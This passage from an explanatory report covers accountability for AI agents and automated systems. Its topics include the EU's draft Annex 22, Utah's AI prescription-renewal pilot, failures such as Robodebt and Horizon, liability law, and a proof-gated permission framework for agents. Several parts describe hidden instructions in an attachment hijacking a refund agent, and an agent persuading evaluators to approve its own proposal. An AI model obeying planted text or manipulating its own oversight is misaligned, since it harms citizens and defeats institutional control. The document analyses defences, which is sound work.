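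European regulators have proposed a much stricter rule. In July 2025 they opened the European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, which covered a revised Annex 11 and a new Annex 22 on AI. PharmTech (2025) reported that the revised Annex 11 would strengthen controls on audit trails and electronic signatures. The draft *Annex 22* published by PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates, covers only models that give the same output for the same input and do not keep learning while in use. Under the draft, large language models "should not be used in critical GMP [good manufacturing practice] applications", meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

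An agent that decided whether a batch met its specification would clearly fall under this ban. An agent that only summarises the batch file for the Qualified Person is harder to classify, because an omission from the summary could still lead that person to certify a bad batch.

The draft sets demanding conditions for the models it allows. A company must test a model on data that its developers have not used, and the model must do at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company has to know how well that process worked. If the company tests a model less thoroughly because it only advises a human operator, the company should also monitor the operator's performance, and may have to review every output. Few other rules on human oversight require evidence that the human does it well.

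Annex 22 is not yet in force. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Final Minutes* (2026) from a June meeting, publication was planned for early 2027, and the agency is reconsidering what the annex will include about language models.

### A prescription renewal

A licensed prescriber normally has to renew a patient's prescription for medicines such as blood-pressure tablets, but in Utah an AI agent can do most of this work. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive rules for companies that want to test AI products, and in January 2026 the state made a 12-month agreement with the company Doctronic. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that state and federal laws do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived those requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

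The patient confirms that she is in Utah, and the system retrieves a record of the medicines that pharmacies have supplied to her. It asks about side effects, allergies and whether the drug is still working, and checks for interactions with her other medicines. It may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or prescribe controlled substances. The list of eligible drugs has about 190 entries and leaves out injectables and short courses of antibiotics. The system must pass the case to a physician if it is complicated or the information conflicts. According to Healthesystems, pharmacists can see that a renewal came from the AI and can send it to a Doctronic physician.

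Human review becomes lighter as the pilot progresses. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes three phases. In phase one, a licensed physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, a clinician reviews each renewal soon after the system issues it, and in phase three, clinicians review only a random sample. Doctronic may be planning a lighter phase two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in that phase.

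Accounts of the length of phase one differ as well. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) says it covers the first 250 patients, whereas Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* says it covers the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The difference matters because 250 cases are too few to rule out uncommon errors. Even if physicians found no harmful renewals among 250, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence.

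The dispensing record is independent evidence that a pharmacy supplied the drug, but weaker evidence that the patient should keep taking it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what such a record can miss, including recent blood tests, new kidney disease and a pregnancy. If a hospital doctor has stopped the drug but the old prescription still looks active, renewing it would be another case of stale authorisation.

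The memorandum considers whether Doctronic should have to obtain a patient's full health record, or offer the patient a free telehealth appointment, before it renews a prescription. The Office recommended a softer rule, under which Doctronic would encourage patients to choose one of these options and record their reasons if they declined both. The Office noted that about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary-care provider and might lose access under a strict rule. It also noted that Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills using only a pharmacy's own records, though it conceded that pharmacists talk to patients in person and that a full history matters most in long-term illness.

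The Office also argued, less convincingly, that a full record would add little because the list already excluded the drugs for which one matters most. But the same memorandum proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list and requiring current laboratory results for the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban. These changes suggest that the list still included drugs that depend on such information.

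In May, the state published results from the first five months. Fierce Healthcare reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved. The 97% figure makes the system look better than it should, because a second opinion could turn a disagreement into an approval but not an approval into a disagreement. Among the cases the system escalated on clinical grounds, physicians thought it had been too cautious in 31%.

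The sample was small, and these physicians worked with Doctronic. They judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they could catch a bad conclusion but could easily miss a diagnosis the AI had never found. The state has begun an independent review. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Doctronic had earlier told regulators that its system matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. But treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a long-term drug is still suitable.

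Error reporting depends heavily on Doctronic itself. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly figures on accepted and denied requests and on how often physicians agreed. Doctronic must also report complaints and any harm to a patient "of which Participant becomes aware". A patient who bleeds badly on a renewed anticoagulant may go to a hospital that has never heard of Doctronic, so the company might never learn of the bleed.

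About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had heard of no serious safety incidents. Its status update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, adds that outside testers had found weaknesses a hostile user might exploit, and that there was not yet robust evidence of benefits. The absence of known incidents is only mildly reassuring, given how the reporting works.

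The agreement leaves patients free to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office wants to stop the company from applying these terms to renewals.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. It argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical assessment, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*. The state refused because physicians were still approving every renewal. That is a fair reason in phase one, but it would not justify phase three. The state had expanded the experiment to four pilots by October, and the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on, according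 to Bruce (2026) in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*.

### Checking first or supervising afterwards

Medicine manufacturing has the strictest evidence rules of the three. Someone must test samples from each batch before its release, and a good record with earlier batches or a well-written file can't replace this test. Before making a payment, a bank must confirm that the customer approved it and, in the euro area, check the payee's name against the account. The bank leaves the reason for the payment to the customer and handles most mistakes through later disputes. Utah's pilot starts by requiring a physician's approval before each prescription renewal and is meant to move eventually to spot checks after patients have received their medicine.

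Cost probably explains part of these differences. One set of laboratory tests covers thousands of tablets, but a bank that investigated the reason for every payment would have to start again with each one. How easily an action can be undone does not fully explain the differences. An instant euro transfer arrives within ten seconds and can be very hard to recover, whereas a manufacturer can at least recall tablets that nobody has taken.

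Companies object that strict checks slow down routine work, and in health care the delay can itself do harm. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that failing to take prescribed medicine causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from friction in getting a prescription. He counts being unable to afford the medicine as friction too, so making prescriptions easier to get would not by itself save 30% of those lives. Utah's Office accepted the general point and declined to impose the full-record rule on every patient, but it asked for stricter checks on the riskier drugs. US banking supervisors have also allowed for the burden of compliance by advising each bank to fit its model controls to its size and risks.

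In medicine manufacturing, GMP Publishing reports that many respondents to the Annex 22 consultation opposed a categorical ban on language models and wanted the rules to depend on how critical each use is. These responses led the European Medicines Agency to hold a workshop on the subject in the summer of 2026. In its announcement, *Good manufacturing practice*, the agency asked experts what validation data, stress tests and failure analyses would show that guardrails are reliable. It also asked whether, for some critical decisions, no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough.

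## What courts and inquiries found when automated systems made errors

Courts and inquiries have examined several failures of automated systems in detail, but none of the cases described here involved an AI agent. Robodebt in Australia, Horizon in the United Kingdom and MiDAS in Michigan were conventional programs that followed rules written in advance. US officials used ChatGPT to label humanities grants in 2025, but people carried out the cancellations. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information. The cases are still relevant to agents because they show what happens when an institution treats a computer's output as proof, and who bears the consequences.

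### Robodebt

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records mostly show income for a whole year. Between 2015 and 2019, under the Robodebt program, the welfare agency compared these records with the income people had reported. If someone did not explain a difference, the program spread the income evenly over the period the employer had given. A casual worker who earned A$26,000 in six months and nothing in the next six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The program would calculate a debt for the months on benefits, even though the worker had reported everything correctly.

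The agency treated the average as proof of the debt and left people to disprove it, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. In *Amato v Commonwealth* (2019), the government conceded that an average could not prove that Deanna Amato owed the money it had demanded. The program's arithmetic was correct, so checking for software bugs would not have found the problem.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)* (2021), Australia's Federal Court recorded that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. A royal commission, the country's most powerful form of public inquiry, heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the government claimed debts from them.

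The commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging would need a change in the law. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. The national anti-corruption body declined to investigate six people the royal commission had referred to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025.

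The government refunded the money it had collected and dropped the remaining debts. It also paid A$112 million, including legal costs, to settle a class action. After the royal commission revealed more about what officials had known, the government agreed in September 2025 to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval.

### Horizon and the presumption about computers

From 1999, the Post Office required sub-postmasters, who ran its branches, to keep their accounts on Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon sometimes showed a shortfall in a branch's accounts. The Post Office demanded that sub-postmasters make up these shortfalls, and it used Horizon's figures as evidence that they had stolen money or falsified their accounts. In 2007 it won a civil case against Lee Castleton, who represented himself, over an alleged shortfall of about £26,000. The judgment also left him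 with £321,000 in legal costs.

Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases connected with Horizon, including about 700 whom the Post Office had prosecuted itself. The public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams reported in July 2025 that about 10,000 people were eligible for redress and that at least 13 may have killed themselves because of what happened.

In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), a case brought by 555 claimants, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls on many occasions, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the others by statute in 2024. The Post Office settled the 555 claims for about £58 million, most of which went on legal and funding costs. Later schemes were more generous, and by mid-2025 total payments had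 reached about £1 billion. Fujitsu has accepted a moral obligation to contribute to compensation, but public money has funded the payments so far.

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, a statute required prosecutors to show that the computer that produced their evidence had worked properly. Parliament repealed that rule after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, criticised it as impractical. A defendant could still challenge the computer's reliability, but sub-postmasters had little chance of doing so because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error logs.

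Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the presumption, but this did not itself change the law. *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (Marshall and colleagues, 2021) proposed an intermediate rule. Anyone relying on a computer's record would have to disclose known faults, audits and security standards, and would have to prove reliability only if that material raised doubts.

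Replacing the presumption might not have been enough to prevent the sub-postmasters' convictions. The Court of Appeal quashed them because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly and to disclose what it knew. A prosecutor willing to withhold a list of faults could still do so under Marshall's rule, but the defence could demand the list without first suspecting a particular bug.

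### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The system compared what claimants and employers had reported about the claimants' work. When the reports differed, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account that the person no longer checked. If the claimant did not answer in time, MiDAS could record a finding of fraud without staff reviewing the case.

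The agency therefore treated a mismatch followed by no response as proof of intent to deceive. Those it accused had to repay their benefits plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and the state took their wages and tax refunds to collect the money.

The agency later reviewed 40,195 findings that MiDAS had made alone and found that 85% were wrong. It also reviewed 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part, and 44% of those were wrong. Staff involvement may not explain the whole difference, since the two groups could have contained different kinds of cases. But with an error rate of 44%, merely having a person somewhere in the process was poor protection against wrong findings.

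Michigan refunded about US$21 million to claimants. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the state's Supreme Court held that people could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process, which includes fair notice and a hearing. The state then agreed to pay another US$20 million. Without that ruling, claimants might have recovered the money the state had taken but nothing for the bankruptcies and lost homes that some said had followed.

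### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that supports scholarship and public programmes. The grants were worth over $100 million. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team, had searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal" and "gay". They also asked ChatGPT whether each grant related "at all to DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. They requested a yes or no answer with an explanation in fewer than 120 characters. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*, the staff never told ChatGPT how they defined DEI.

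Text written by ChatGPT became the recorded reasons for ending grants. ChatGPT linked a museum of metalwork to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) because the museum promoted "understanding and inclusivity in the field". The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) found in a May ruling that 1,057 grants had ended solely because the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) considered them related to DEI, and that DOGE had not reviewed the applications. Scholars, writers and research organisations were among those who lost grants they had already been awarded.

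Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, was legally in charge of the grants but had little control over the cancellations. He disagreed with the label on a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an 1873 attack on Black people in Louisiana, but its grant was cancelled anyway. DOGE put his signature on the cancellation letters, so anyone reading one would have thought that he had made the decision.

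The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. Judge Colleen McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument", as quoted in WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026). Justin Fox, a DOGE staff member, had also testified that he agreed with ChatGPT's assessment of the documentary, so the judge could hold the government responsible for reasons its own staff had adopted.

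The judge ruled that the cancellations violated free speech and equal protection and that DOGE had no authority to make them. Better explanations would not have made the cancellations lawful. She wrote that many of the labels were obviously incoherent, but that this did not matter to the free-speech claim. The case therefore does not settle whether a machine-written explanation can satisfy public bodies' duties to have evidence and give reasons.

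The judge ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation letters but did not require it to pay the grants immediately. The government's appeal is before the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, according to the *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* case page from the Constitutional Accountability Center, an advocacy group.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died in 2022. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. But the airline did not give the discount after travel, as another page on its website explained. When Air Canada refused to pay him, Moffatt used a screenshot of the chatbot's answer as evidence.

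In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case involving one customer, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and could not expect customers to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

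The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. Air Canada provided little information about how the chatbot worked, so it is unclear from the decision whether the chatbot used a language model. But the result did not depend on the technology, and the same reasoning would apply at least as strongly if an airline's AI agent booked the wrong ticket.

### What carries over to AI agents

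An institution can't use these cases to estimate how often an AI agent would make mistakes, because they are well known only because they went badly wrong, and they leave out the many programs that worked. An agent might even have avoided some of the harm by noticing from a welfare file that a person had lost a job halfway through the year and asking for payslips.

But an agent's mistakes could be harder to find. Once the Australian government accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could search for debts that relied on averaging and refund them together. An agent might misread an attachment in one file and apply the wrong rule in another. The institution would then need to know what the agent had relied on in each case, or reopen every case.

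The cases also give good reason to doubt that approval alone is worth much. Michigan's staff were involved in thousands of wrong findings, and an American official's signature appeared on letters cancelling at least one grant that he thought DOGE had mislabelled. An institution that records only who approved a change would struggle to tell these approvals from careful ones.

### Dividing the responsibility

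Suppose the revenue department's agents wrongly close a person's grievance and pay the INR 5,000 refund to someone else. The department should put the matter right without asking the citizen to work out which company caused the error, because it chose to use the agents, gave them access and acted in its own name. It can seek the money from its suppliers later. The tribunal took a similar view of Air Canada, which had to compensate Moffatt even though it blamed the chatbot.

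A claim against the department might still require proof that it was at fault. *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that whoever deploys an agent can be liable under existing legal doctrines. The department could be liable for negligently choosing an unsuitable agent or for failing to supervise it. If it had enough control over the agent, it might also be vicariously liable, meaning responsible for the agent's conduct as an employer is for its staff's. Courts have had few chances to test these arguments, and public bodies often have legal protections that private companies lack.

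Accountable officials, such as the tahsildar in this case, seldom pay damages themselves, but they may have to explain their conduct to a court or inquiry and can face disciplinary action. It would be unfair to blame a tahsildar who had never seen the refund request and had no power to stop it. A senior official who had allowed the agents to make payments without a check would be more at fault. The Robodebt inquiry looked beyond the staff who processed debts to the ministers and senior officials who had created or defended the scheme.

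The vendor that sold the department its agents should answer for faults in its own work, such as a design that passes text from an attachment straight to the payment tool. How much the department can recover will usually depend on the contract, which can require the vendor to keep logs, report known faults and compensate the department for certain losses. A small local authority may have to accept the vendor's standard terms, which often exclude most of these losses. If the authority always pays, the vendor has less reason to improve its product. This is a reasonable objection to making institutions responsible, but the person harmed has even less bargaining power than the authority, so the answer is to give institutions stronger claims against vendors.

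The company that developed the underlying model is usually less directly involved, and may never have known that the department was using its model to issue refunds. It would have much more responsibility if it had advertised the model as suitable for unsupervised payments or concealed a known defect. The department would struggle to prove either without access to the developer's tests.

Finally, the user may be to blame. A citizen who hid instructions in an attachment to obtain a refund has probably committed fraud, but someone who innocently forwarded a document containing hidden text has not. A user may also be hard to identify or live abroad. Chaffer and colleagues warn that an operator could redeploy an agent under a new identity and leave its earlier liabilities behind. They propose non-transferable digital credentials, but these would help only if a court could trace them to a person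 or company able to pay. Even that may not be enough across borders. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* notes that enforcement generally depends on states and their domestic courts.

### Contracts made by software

US law on contracts made by software is older than today's AI agents. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute completed in 1999 and adopted by 49 states, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts at least partly without a person reviewing what it does. This definition is broad enough to include an AI agent.

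Under section 14, electronic agents can form a contract with each other even if nobody knew of the agents' actions or had read the terms. A person can also form a contract with someone else's electronic agent. The drafters' comments describe the program as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. A company therefore cannot escape a purchase merely by showing that no employee approved it.

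Under Section 10, if two parties have agreed on a way to detect errors and only one uses it, that party may avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by using it. A person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as ordering 100 books instead of 10, can also cancel if the agent offered no chance to prevent or correct the error. The person must report the mistake promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and not have benefited from them.

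This helps people less when their own agents make mistakes. The software that bought eggs for $31 was working for the journalist, who had not mistyped an order on a shop's website himself. He would have to rely on other rules, such as the ordinary law of mistake, or on his agreement with the company that supplied the agent. A shop that shows a confirmation page has probably also met section 10's requirements, even if the customer's agent clicks through it in a fraction of a second.

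The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts model commercial laws for countries to adopt, dealt with surprising behaviour more directly in its 2024 *Model Law on Automated Contracting*. The law attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. But the other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that. If a purchasing agent offered €9 million for a €900 printer, the seller could hardly claim to have thought the buyer intended it, but the buyer would find it much harder to get out of an offer of €1,100.

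The model law has no force in a country until its legislature enacts it. Like UETA, it mainly concerns dealings between parties. Both can help determine whether a government department has bought a printer, but they do not give an agent the legal power to cancel a benefit or amend a land register.

### Defective products

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which will apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers can be liable for harm from a defective product even if they were not careless. If a defective model is a component of a larger system, its developer can be liable alongside the company that made the system. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

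Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage, including death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not used solely for professional purposes, and the loss or corruption of data that is not used for professional purposes. A patient in the EU who suffered a serious bleed because an AI system had wrongly renewed an anticoagulant could have a claim. The directive does not cover purely financial loss, so someone who lost €5,000 to a mistaken payment could not use it to recover the money. It also would not cover most of the money wrongly taken through a scheme like Robodebt.

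The directive makes some claims easier to prove. A claimant with a plausible case can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely. The manufacturer may then try to rebut the presumption.

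The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove fault-based claims against companies that make or use AI, but the European Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. National law, which differs between member states, will therefore still govern many financial losses caused by AI agents.

### Putting a wrong record right

Repairing the damage takes more than working out who should pay. Just Security's article lists effective remedies for those affected among the things governments and companies should ensure. An institution needs to arrange these remedies before its agent makes a mistake, because many people will have neither the time nor the money to sue.

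A person cannot challenge a decision without knowing about it. Amato learned of her alleged debt after the government had taken her tax refund, because it had sent its letters to an old address. Michigan sent messages to accounts that people had stopped using. A notice should say what has changed, which facts the institution relied on and how to challenge them. The institution needs some confirmation that the notice arrived before treating silence as an answer. For a serious accusation such as fraud, it would be safer not to treat silence as proof.

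Enforcement should stop while someone is seriously disputing the record. A refund may come too late for a person who has already missed a rent payment. Some people will dispute correct debts to gain time, so an institution may need deadlines and exceptions, such as when there is evidence that someone is hiding assets. The pause also has to apply to everyone collecting the money, including tax offices and private debt collectors.

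Correcting a mistake in the original database may leave it in every system that has copied the data. If a land register wrongly shows a debt on a house, a bank may still have the old entry after the registrar removes it. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, an organisation that corrects personal data must tell each recipient of the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It can only do this reliably if it knows who the recipients are, so an agent that sends records to other systems needs to keep a list of where it sent them. The UK's 2024 Act quashing the Horizon convictions also required ministers to take reasonable steps to identify the convictions and notify the convicting courts.

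A refund returns what the institution took but does not cover the interest on a loan, a lost business or time in prison. Proving these losses can take years, and some Horizon claimants died before receiving full compensation. The British government eventually offered people with quashed convictions a choice between a fixed £600,000 and an individual assessment of their losses. The choice matters because a fixed payment is too high for some people and too low for others. A fixed payment also spares claimants from reconstructing accounts they may have lost more than a decade ago.

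The burden of proof often decides whether anyone receives these remedies. In Robodebt and Horizon, it fell in practice on people who could not see how the system had reached its figure. An institution that uses an agent to claim a debt or stop a benefit should have to produce evidence for the action when the person affected disputes it. The agent's explanation would not be enough, because it may repeat the mistake. If the institution has not kept the records, it should not benefit from their absence. The citizen would still have to provide facts that only they know, such as a change of address or income paid in cash, but would not have to find a bug in someone else's software.

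## A formal design in which permission comes from a recorded proof

An institution can produce evidence for an agent's action only if it collected and kept that evidence. He and Yu have designed a system that requires this before an agent can act. The agent has no permission to change anything itself. It proposes a change, the system assembles the relevant facts and rules in a structured record, and several evaluators check that record. The system creates a permission only if they approve, and the permission covers only that change. He and Yu published the design in two stages, OpenKedge in April 2026 and the Distributed Trust Framework in May.

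### OpenKedge

In OpenKedge, an agent proposes an outcome instead of issuing a command. The system looks up the current state of whatever the proposal would affect. A policy engine, which is software that applies written rules to given facts, then approves, rejects or escalates the proposal. The engine returns the same answer for the same input.

Approval produces an "execution contract", C = (a, r, t), where a is the permitted action, r the resource it may affect and t the time limit. The system enforces the contract by issuing a scoped credential, a short-lived access right that allows only that action on that resource. The system also logs every step and links the entries with cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from the content, so anyone checking the log can detect later changes.

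OpenKedge also settles conflicts between proposals by giving each one a priority of α × authority + β × trust. Authority depends on the proposer's role, trust is a score between 0 and 1 based on past performance, and the institution chooses the weights α and β. The system ignores proposals that are too old and escalates ties.

One of He and Yu's sample rules forbids an agent from changing a business's status if the owner updated it within the past hour and the agent's trust score is below 0.8. This rule would not stop an agent with a score of 0.9 from overruling the owner a minute later. A priority score determines which entry is kept, but that entry may still be wrong. For a land register, escalating such conflicts to an official would be safer.

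The OpenKedge paper reports tests on simulated cloud systems. In one scenario, an agent proposed shrinking a group of servers during peak traffic, and the policy engine blocked the change because it had access to the traffic figures. In another test, the same 10,000 proposals were submitted repeatedly and received identical decisions each time. That consistency helps auditors, although a badly written rule would also produce the same wrong decision every time. People have to write the rules by hand, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation.

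OpenKedge assumes that hidden instructions will succeed in taking over an agent, and it tries to limit what the agent can then do rather than prevent the takeover. This is a sensible assumption for the revenue department, whose agents have to read whatever citizens send them.

### What the proof contains

If a single policy engine approves a request and issues a credential, one fault in that engine can let a harmful action through, and an auditor may find only the word "approve" in the log. The Distributed Trust Framework is meant to solve both problems. It can be added to OpenKedge or to any other system that intercepts agents' requests before they take effect.

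The framework starts with the agent's proposal I, the relevant context C and the applicable policy P. (C meant a contract in the earlier paper.) A function f combines them into a Justification Proof:

JP = f(I, C, P) = (M, S, Π, R, B)

Its five fields are:

- M, the mutation specification, which is the exact change in a standard form.
- S, a snapshot of the facts that matter to the decision, as the system found them at the time.
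- Π, the policy basis, meaning the rules that the system applied and their versions.
- R, the assessment of whether the change is admissible and how risky it is, which determines how much approval it needs.
- B, the boundary, or the most that any resulting permission may allow.

The boundary B = (μ, ρ, τ, Ω) consists of the action μ, the resources ρ, the period τ and the obligations Ω, which are conditions that must still hold when the action happens. For example, B might allow one specific cloud server to be shut down during a five-minute period, provided that a last check finds no traffic.

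The agent supplies only the proposal, and the system builds the proof in four steps. It rewrites the proposal in standard form to get M, looks up the facts for S, applies the policy to get Π and R, and derives B from them. In the prototype, the facts come from sources such as inventories, ownership records and a database of dependencies between systems.

He and Yu require the proof to contain every assumption that matters to the decision, either directly or through a reference to a stored document that nobody can change. Evaluators and auditors can then judge the proposal again without reconstructing what the agent was thinking. The proof must also set the limits of the permission, which a paragraph of prose could not do reliably. They do not accept a natural-language explanation or a transcript of the agent's reasoning as proof. An explanation is only the agent's own account, and a transcript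 would show how the agent arrived at its proposal, but an agent can reason carefully from a false document.

Researchers have tested whether agents describe their own actions truthfully, but an institution using this design could decide on a proposal without knowing the answer.

Accounts of the framework differ on whether the proof includes the agent's reasoning. *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (2026) describes an agent presenting a chain of evidence, including its "derived reasoning path", for the system to validate before it authorises the change. If evaluators gave weight to that path, a persuasive agent could again influence its own approval. The May paper's version is safer because it keeps the agent's reasoning out of the proof.

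The word "proof" may also suggest more certainty than the framework provides. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) proposes a proof in the stricter, cryptographic sense, which could show that private data satisfy an authorisation rule without revealing the data. A Justification Proof is closer to a well-organised case file that evaluators can read and disagree about. He and Yu themselves write that a proof alone is only a claim.

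### How the evaluators decide

Each evaluator receives the same proof and returns a signed attestation a = (v, d, ω), where v identifies the evaluator, d is its decision to approve, reject or abstain, and ω contains any objections or conditions. The set of all attestations is A.

The institution sets the rules for combining them in what the authors call governance metadata, Γ. This states how many approvals the change needs (k), how many rejections are enough to stop it (r), and which evaluators have a veto. The decision D = q(A, Γ) is then:

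- reject, if any evaluator with a veto rejects the proof, or if at least r evaluators reject it;
- approve, if no evaluator with a veto rejects it, fewer than r evaluators reject it and at least k approve it;
- escalate, in every other case.

Suppose there are seven evaluators, k is 4 and r is 2. If five approve, one without a veto rejects and one abstains, the system approves the change. If three approve, one rejects and three abstain, it escalates. A majority can therefore outvote a lone evaluator that has detected a real problem, so an institution should give a veto to any evaluator that checks something the others cannot check.

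The prototype has seven evaluators of five kinds. Two check policy, two check the state of dependent systems, one assesses risk, one simulates the effects and one passes cases to a person. A low-risk change needs three approvals from at least two kinds of evaluator, and a high-risk change needs four from at least three kinds. For protected resources, the evaluators that check dependent systems and the one that passes cases to a person can each veto a change. The prototype mixes kinds of evaluator because each can fail differently. For example, a policy checker may apply the right rule to old data, while a human reviewer may understand the purpose of a request but overlook a malformed field.

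After approval, a component called the broker issues a scoped credential, the Execution Identity: EI = h(JP, A, Γ). The function h converts the approved proof into access rights, and the broker may make these narrower than B but never wider. Before forwarding the agent's attempted action X, the broker checks that the credential covers it.

The system stores everything in one evidence record:

EC = (I, C, P, JP, A, Γ, D, EI, X, O)

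O is the observed outcome. The record includes dissenting attestations as well as the final decision, so an auditor can tell a clear approval from a contested one. It also covers refused proposals. In an emergency the institution may relax the approval requirements, but it must still produce a proof, issue a narrow credential, keep the record and review the case afterwards.

This would help a public body meet its duty to give its true reasons, because a court could see the system's grounds for approving the action at the time. It might not satisfy the majority in *Pintarich*, who looked for a conclusion reached by an authorised official. Seven programs could approve a refund without any official considering it. To address this, a department could use Γ to require an official's approval for every refund.

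*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) also argues that an institution must be able to reconstruct the process behind an agent's decision, not just explain the decision. Its four empirical studies found that evidence could break down at outside providers, when several agents coordinated and when versions changed. An institution using the framework would face similar difficulties if, for instance, one of its evaluators relied on an outside model that the supplier later replaced, because the old attestation would remain but nobody could repeat the check.

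### The invariants and their assumptions

An invariant is a condition that must hold every time a system runs. The framework has four, which apply to the high-stakes actions that an institution places under its control:

- Proof-bound execution: if an action X takes place, there is a proof JP = f(I, C, P) for it.
- Consensus-gated authority: if a credential EI exists, then q(A, Γ) = approve.
- Non-escalation: Scope(EI) ⪯ B, meaning that the credential's action, resources, period and obligations are no broader than the boundary allows.
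- Evidence completeness: every proposal has exactly one complete evidence record, whatever the decision.

These properties are derived from four assumptions: the underlying system enforces the limits in a credential (A1), nobody can secretly change or delete the evidence (A2), the system approves a proof only when the configured approval requirements are met (A3), and the stored proof and context correspond to the action under evaluation (A4). The derivation also assumes that attackers have not compromised the framework's components and that agents cannot bypass it.

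The invariants follow almost immediately from these assumptions. For example, if the system issues credentials only after approval, every credential it issues has been approved. The mathematics is most useful as a list of assumptions for an institution to check. If one of the revenue department's agents still has an old password for the payment system, it can pay a refund without any proof, and the framework can't stop it.

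The assumptions do not cover whether the facts in S are true. A4 requires the proof to match the action and the recorded context, but that context may be wrong.

### The refund, field by field

Suppose the citizen in the revenue department's case paid INR 7,000, the correct fee for a residential plot. The action agent still proposes the INR 5,000 refund because the attachment contains a hidden claim of a settlement.

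M would be "refund INR 5,000 of this fee to this account". Closing the grievance is a separate change and would need its own proof.

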